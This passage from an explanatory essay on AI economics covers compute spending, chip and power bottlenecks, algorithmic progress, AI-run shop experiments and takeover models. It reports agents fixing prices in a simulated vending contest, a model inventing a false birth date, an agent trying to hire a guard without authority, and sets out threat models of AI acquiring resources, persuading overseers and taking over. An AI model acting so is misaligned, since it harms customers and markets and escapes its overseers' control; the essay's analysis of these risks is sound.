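In the modest scenario, the equipment would cost more than everything that owners of capital gained from AI. The difference would have to come from investors' losses or from money that now goes to workers. If the owners of the equipment got a fifth of that gain, they would fall about $397 billion short of its cost, an amount equal to 2.5% of the $16 trillion that US employers spend on labour each year. Kshirsagar concluded that current spending looks like a bet on the substantial scenario.

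AI companies would have to replace work worth much more than the 2.5% transfer, because they don't get the full wage for the work they replace. In the example of the $60 job, the customer paid $6 for work worth $33. At that ratio, AI would have to do work worth $2.6 trillion, about a sixth of the US wage bill, to bring in $480 billion. Kshirsagar doubts that AI companies can capture so much, because employers, workers and customers usually share the gains from higher productivity, and AI has so far automated tasks rather than whole jobs.

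His total is probably too low, since he leaves out returns to investors. Truthdig cites a calculation by the *Economist* that AI needs about $3 trillion of revenue by 2030, almost a tenth of wages in rich countries, to earn a conventional return. Equipment may also wear out sooner than he assumes, and a four-year life would raise the yearly cost in 2030 from $480 billion to about $570 billion. On the other hand, he compares the cost of American data centres with gains to the American economy alone, although many of their customers are abroad. AI companies can also take revenue from other software rather than from wages.

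Truthdig cites a *Financial Times* estimate that Anthropic needs $600 billion of revenue a year to give investors a 20% return. That is nearly nine times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue grew 47% a quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in a year and a half. At 10% a quarter, it would take almost six years, by which time many of the chips it is leasing now would be obsolete.

### Chips, power and building time

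A company with the money to buy more compute still has to wait for chips to be made. Separate factories make processors and memory, and other plants package them, joining them so closely that data can move between them very fast. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays finished chips. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports that he expects an enormous shortage of memory, worse than any shortage of processors or power.

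Installing finished chips adds a further delay. Chip makers had shipped about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes six, only 12 million were. Because the stock is tripling every year, even a short delay leaves a large part of it idle.

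Power is harder to judge. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, reopened nuclear plants and grid upgrades. Four years at that pace would supply 80 gigawatts, about half of the 156 that the consultancy McKinsey projects data centres worldwide will need by 2030. But each data centre also has to be connected to that supply. Epoch AI's list of what makes a site usable includes a large power connection, permits, electrical equipment and a construction team, all of which undeveloped land lacks. Anthropic's project used several developers who already controlled usable sites, so that it could build on all of them at once. This adds capacity faster but doesn't shorten the time each building takes.

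| What is growing | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| World AI compute in 2025 | About 3-fold |
| OpenAI's compute, 2023 to 2025 | About 4-fold |
| OpenAI's data-centre power, 2023 to 2025 | About 3-fold |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 1.7-fold |

Epoch AI later estimated, in November 2026, that the world's compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. AI can grow much faster than the electricity supply because it started with a small share of that supply and because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt, though neither its share nor chip efficiency can rise indefinitely. According to a page from Stanford, energy capacity grows only 15% a year and this limits usable compute. Taken literally, that limit would rule out growth that has already happened.

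A similar limit applies to the leading companies' share of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling it, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, as much as all US labour costs today.

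Whether money or hardware is the bottleneck depends on the borrower. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI companies. The technology news site The Information called capital the main bottleneck, but it was looking at different borrowers. Anthropic has suppliers willing to guarantee its debts, while a small data-centre company may have none. Anthropic's third quarter supports Epoch AI's conclusion, because the company had plenty of cash and still couldn't get enough compute at the normal price.

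### Would high earnings speed up construction?

Carl Shulman, the researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that if each chip earned far more than it cost, companies would go to extraordinary lengths to build more. The Information reports an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. In the reinvestment model, if a $50 billion site earns 80% of its cost in a year, as the bookkeeping company's hardware does, opening a month late costs the owner $3.3 billion. If each AI copy netted $1 million a year on $50,000 of hardware, the same delay would cost $83 billion, more than the site itself. The owner would then be willing to pay double for generators and night shifts, or to build a second chip factory in case the first ran late.

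Shulman makes a strong case for how much companies would be willing to spend, but a weaker one for how much time that spending would save in the first few years. The machines that make chips are themselves scarce and complicated, so extra money at first mostly raises the price of existing hardware, as happened with H100 rents in 2026.

AI could eventually do the building, leading to what Forethought calls an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories. Forethought expects this to start more slowly than an explosion in software, because each new robot needs its own metal, motors and place on an assembly line, while a company can copy a better algorithm onto every chip it owns within minutes. At first, AI would mainly direct human workers and make them more productive. Forethought estimates that once robots could replace those workers, the number of robots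 and factories could double about once a year with present-day physical technology, and faster as the technology improved.

The stock of AI compute already more than doubles each year, which would be extremely fast growth for heavy industry. Today's chip makers can support that growth by taking workers, electricity and factory space from the rest of the economy. Robots that double every year would expand the economy they draw on, so their growth could continue for much longer.

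### Getting more from the same chips

A company that can't get more hardware can still look for better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute.

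Some of his evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. The improvement came from later training, in which models practise tasks such as coding, rather than from pretraining. Later training also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't show that the models improved without using more of it.

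*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. If compute also grew 2.6-fold in a year, effective compute would grow almost 16-fold, and algorithms would account for nearly two thirds of the doublings. This suggests that a company could keep most of its pace even if its supply of chips stopped growing.

That conclusion holds only if algorithms keep improving without more compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose compute doubles half as often. Effective compute would still grow almost tenfold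 a year if algorithmic progress kept its pace, but only fourfold if that progress halved too.

Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that saves almost no compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. With such algorithms, some of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time. He would like them to publish the data that would settle the question.

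Better algorithms also let a company run more copies of its AI with the same earnings. If efficiency rose sixfold, the bookkeeping company's $2 million would pay for 240 new copies instead of 40, on the same number of chips.

### Two companies competing for chips

Suppose a leading AI company has 2 million chips and its rival has 1 million. Both can sell all the work their chips do. The table shows where they stand a year later, depending on how quickly they can raise money and how many chips the factories can supply.

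| Case | Leader's chips | Rival's chips | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both triple their chips | 6.0 million | 3.0 million | 2.0 times |
| The leader's financing comes six months late | 3.5 million | 3.0 million | 1.2 times |
| Only 3 million new chips exist, and each buys half | 3.5 million | 2.5 million | 1.4 times |
| Only 3 million new chips exist, and the leader buys 2.5 million | 4.5 million | 1.5 million | 3.0 times |

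When chips are plentiful, a six-month delay in raising money eliminates most of the lead of a company that starts the year earning twice as much as its rival. When chips are scarce, both companies grow more slowly, but the leader can end up further ahead because every chip it buys is one its rival can't have. Keeping chips from rivals gives a company a reason to sign contracts years in advance, besides needing the compute.

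Better algorithms can change the companies' ranking again. If the rival in the last case makes its algorithms three times as efficient, it matches the leader with a third of the chips. This lasts only until the leader finds or copies the same improvement, which may take months, while the leader's chip contracts can last for years.

AI companies also rent compute from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a rival AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. Renting gave Anthropic working chips much sooner than building could have, but it didn't add to the world's stock of compute. At full delivery, the SpaceX agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, so a quarter's rent is close to Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter. From early 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but most of the compute Anthropic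 books takes at least a year to arrive.

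## What earnings say about an AI system's own resources and power

The 100 copies of the bookkeeping system net $4 million a year, all of which belongs to the company that owns them. The company decides how much to spend on hardware and how much to pay its shareholders, and it could shut the system down at any time and keep the money.

In the example of the $60 job, the customer kept $27 of the $33 the work was worth, $4 went to compute and the developer kept $2. With less competition the developer would get more, but the system would still get nothing. A high wage-equivalent value therefore shows only that somebody stands to gain from the system's work.

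### How an AI system could keep what it earns

People and companies can keep their earnings because they have legal capacity, meaning they can own property and sign contracts in their own names. An AI system without legal capacity would depend on someone who has it. Its operator could let it spend from an account, or a person could own things on its behalf and follow its instructions.

Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, including a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna picks the stock, sets the prices and chooses the staff. But Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary, according to News Anyway's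 *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It is also the staff's legal employer, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* notes. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

An AI system can also pay people to act for it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes AI agents that make all the business decisions for seven vending machines in company offices. When an agent asks for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs may provide it for a fee.

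Sign-up forms were a bigger obstacle than bank accounts for the AI-run businesses in a recent Andon Labs experiment. Each business had a US bank account and a debit card from the start. But GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Claude Fable 5.2 wouldn't enter a false date of birth, though Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up.

An AI system with an account in its own name would still have limited use for it if an operator could switch the system off. To be secure, the system would also need to control the hardware it runs on. If 100 copies of one model earn money, somebody also has to decide whether they share one account or have 100 separate ones.

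### AI agents in charge of a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt to have an AI system manage money. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

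Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

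The shop did much better in a second phase with newer models, according to Anthropic's December 2025 report. It expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic credited most of the improvement to better tools and procedures. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

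A person still had to check every purchase, and the agents remained easy to fool. They nearly broke a 1958 US law by signing a contract for future delivery of onions. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating pay of $10 an hour with a prospective security guard, until a staff member told it that it had no authority to hire. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage to an AI-run kiosk in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the kiosk started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

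Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, is a more expensive version of the same experiment. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic roughly the same amount for the use of its models. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* had the shop down $62,000 a month earlier, which can't also be right unless somebody topped up the account.)

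The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the model fees total $57,500. If all of that had come out of the budget, only about $2,500 would have been left for wages and stock, far too little for three employees and a shop full of goods. Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately.

### Simulated profits and real losses

Vending-Bench is a simulated version of the same business, which lets researchers compare many models under identical conditions. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and pay a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

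GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6 had led early in the year with about $8,000. The best models work at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap suppliers. Andon Labs once calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

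The score leaves out the cost of running the model. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during the simulated year. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, that would cost $2,400 to $4,000, before counting the text the model reads.

A Vending-Bench balance that grows 31-fold in a year couldn't keep growing that fast, because one machine on one street has a limited number of customers and the AI system would have nowhere to reinvest the next $15,000. The benchmark measures how much an AI system earns, but provides almost no information about how fast it could compound those earnings.

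When several models run competing simulated vending machines, they sometimes fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Wages don't limit what an AI system could gain unlawfully, because a wage measures only what people charge for work that someone wants done.

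In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real customers in which AI models invented their own businesses and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

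| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one whose order it could have filled in time. Fable 5.2 sold energy reports to builders and programmes for funerals, but spent about $1,710 to bring in $698. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, close to what it spent, though filling the extra orders would have added to its costs.

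The models' losses exclude the cost of compute. Most human founders would also be losing money 77 hours into a new business, so the experiment is better evidence about what is hard for the models than about how much they could eventually earn.

### How a business differs from paid work

Fable 5.2 can complete 41.3% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, but it couldn't make a profit from any of its five businesses in Andon Labs' latest test. In the freelance test, a client has already decided what to buy, written the instructions and set a price. In the Andon Labs test, the models had to find people who wanted to buy something, and all 12 sales came through paid adverts. Vending-Bench avoids most of the difficulty of finding customers because the simulation supplies them.

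Mistakes also last longer in a business than in freelance work, where a botched job loses the fee. A shopkeeper who buys too many metal cubes still has them the next month. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and as a result one worker was often late. Anthropic cited the need to work for days or weeks without help as a main reason for running Project Vend.

A business's profit is therefore a poor estimate of w. A human manager at Andon Market would draw a salary even while the shop lost money, so Luna's work may be worth something despite the losses. Profit can also be higher than w. If a person would look after a vending machine for $5,000 a year, the wage-equivalent value of that work is $5,000, even if the machine earns $15,000.

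### When the AI does the saving

So far, the owner has chosen the reinvestment share s. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an economy in which AI has taken over the important decisions, including how much to save.

Before the takeover, human thinking limits output, and the economy grows at its historical rate of about 1.75% a year. Afterwards, machines do all the work and make all the decisions, so doubling the machines doubles output. Capital then changes each year by

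output − consumption − wear.

Dividing by capital gives its growth rate:

AI's saving rate × output per unit of capital − δ.

This equation has the same form as the bookkeeping company's growth rate, s × v/k − δ, with output per unit of capital in place of v/k. If output per unit of capital is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, matching the company's values, an AI that saves half of its output grows the economy by 20% a year, and one that saves everything grows it by 60%. The equation has no wage because nobody is selling labour.

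How much would such an AI save? The standard solution for a model of this kind is

growth rate = (output per unit of capital − δ − ρ) ÷ θ,

where ρ is how heavily the AI discounts the future and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 3% and θ at 1.5, values that Growiec and Prettner often use, growth is 38% a year and the AI saves about 73% of output. If θ is 2, it saves 61% and growth falls to 28.5%. "Consumption" here means whatever the AI is trying to produce. That could be goods for people, or something of no use to them.

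Growiec and Prettner instead base their estimate of growth on how fast computing power has grown in the past. They expect about 20% to 30% a year and test values from 5% to 40%. Their numbers are therefore not a forecast of how much an AI would choose to save.

#### An AI system with a small share

An AI's saving rate can matter even without a takeover. If the bookkeeping company let its system keep 10% of net value, the 100 copies would have $400,000 in the first year, enough for eight machines. The company still reinvests half, and shareholders get the rest. Suppose the system keeps everything its own machines earn and spends it all on more machines.

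| After | Company's machines | AI system's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 120 | 8 |
| 3 years | 173 | 47 |
| 5 years | 249 | 160 |
| 7 years | 358 | 465 |

The system overtakes its owner in the seventh year because its stock of machines grows by 60% a year, before counting the company's contribution, while the company's grows by 20%. Both sets of machines do the same work for the same pay, but the system has no shareholders. This result assumes that neither the law nor the company interferes with the system's property for seven years, which is a much stronger assumption than any about wages.

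#### How the takeover happens

Growiec and Prettner give two reasons to expect AI to take over. Companies would hand decisions to AI to cut costs and keep up with competitors that had already done so. And an AI with almost any open-ended goal would have a reason to acquire resources, since more energy and compute help with most goals. Neither requires the AI to have earned anything beforehand. In their model, rapid growth follows the AI's takeover.

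They divide the path to catastrophe into four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that goals which were good at first go wrong later and can't be corrected (p₄). The chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄,

which comes to 19% if each probability is one half.

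Faster growth justifies little extra risk of extinction. With the same values of ρ and θ, someone choosing on humanity's behalf would accept at most a 0.11% chance of immediate extinction in return for growth of 5% a year, and at most 0.30% for growth of 40%. (The limit at 30% growth is 0.28%. The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its table has a probability of 0.0028.) With a lower θ, which means that extra consumption loses its value more slowly, the acceptable risk can be more than a hundred times higher.

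The model's weakest claim is probably that only a takeover can produce explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner treat political and managerial decisions as tasks that must expand along with everything else. But people could set goals and leave the details to AI, much as shareholders do with managers. In Epoch AI's *GATE* simulation, growth can pass 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated and no AI takeover.

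### Could influence shift before output does?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought this could easily happen before world GDP started to grow faster.

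He begins from the idea that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of better AI. They needn't arrive together if different abilities cause them or if one takes longer to show up. For example, AI might become good at politics or military strategy before it can do most jobs. This is hard to rule out, because the order in which AI has acquired skills has surprised people before, but it is also hard to support with evidence.

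His point about cost is stronger. New abilities usually appear first in expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces to transform the economy, but Kokotajlo imagines a single system that costs $1 million a day and directs a political faction from behind the scenes. That is $365 million a year, the same as 6,000 bookkeepers. Unless the system could earn that much from paid work, its net value would be negative and the money loop would never start. Still, $365 million is about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, so a large company or a government could easily afford it.

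He also expects the economy to respond slowly, because companies need years to design products, build factories and get past regulators. An AI system with harmful goals, by contrast, might need only to persuade the people in charge that its safety measures work and its critics are paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. A government in a cold war could also keep its best AI to itself, so that the technology never reached the market.

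Kokotajlo cites European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that growth was already rising by 1700, and that figures for individual countries are more reliable than those for the whole world. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, but thought most of his argument still held. The precedent shows that conquest can come before rapid growth, but not how likely that is with AI.

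Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects large economic effects to come before the point of no return. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than past products, so companies could deploy each generation widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one exists. If he is right, these effects would give warning. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded, and later wrote that the point of no return will probably come first.

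The growth of AI revenue favours Christiano on one point. Companies have sold each generation of AI widely and quickly, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue is $17 billion. But revenue can grow quickly while GDP hardly changes, and regulation may widen the gap. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, so that even very capable systems don't make everyone richer. Chip orders and AI companies' sales should therefore give earlier warning than GDP, but they would reveal little about a system that a government or laboratory kept for its own use.

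### Pay and power in three cases

A bookkeeping system with 10,000 copies would net $400 million a year but have almost no power, because it couldn't spend the money or choose its clients. Its earnings would greatly overstate its influence, and the warning that Christiano expects would be a false alarm, at least about the system itself. The company that owns it would gain influence. The system could gain power too if thousands of firms came to depend on it and no longer had anyone who could do their accounts, because switching it off would then be very disruptive.

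An AI system can also have much more influence than its earnings suggest. If it advises a head of government, its wage-equivalent value is what another adviser would charge, say $150,000 a year, even if its advice decides an election campaign or a war. The same is true of an AI military planner. Neither that value nor GDP would reflect this influence, so Kokotajlo's argument fits this case well. Economic growth would be a warning sign only if companies were also selling similar systems for ordinary work, as Christiano expects.

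Research can also combine low earnings with great power. An AI system doing research might earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year, but an improvement it finds can go into every copy a company runs. If the company uses the system only internally, it has no sales from that work to report, and the first sign outsiders see might be a much better model.

In the last case, people give an AI system resources it hasn't earned. Luna had $100,000 before its shop had sold anything, five times what the shop took in over its first five months. AI companies similarly get much of their money from investors who expect them to earn it later. An AI system that managed a large company's budget or a laboratory's computing cluster could control resources worth billions of dollars without ever having had an income.

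Such a transfer does not appear in economic statistics. If a firm lets an AI system decide how to spend a budget of $1 billion, GDP does not change that day. This supports Kokotajlo's view that control can shift before output does, though the people handing over the budget would know about it and could take it back. Andon Labs, for example, has software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions, and staff who can intervene over Slack or cancel the card. Taking back control would be much harder for a firm whose managers had left years earlier.
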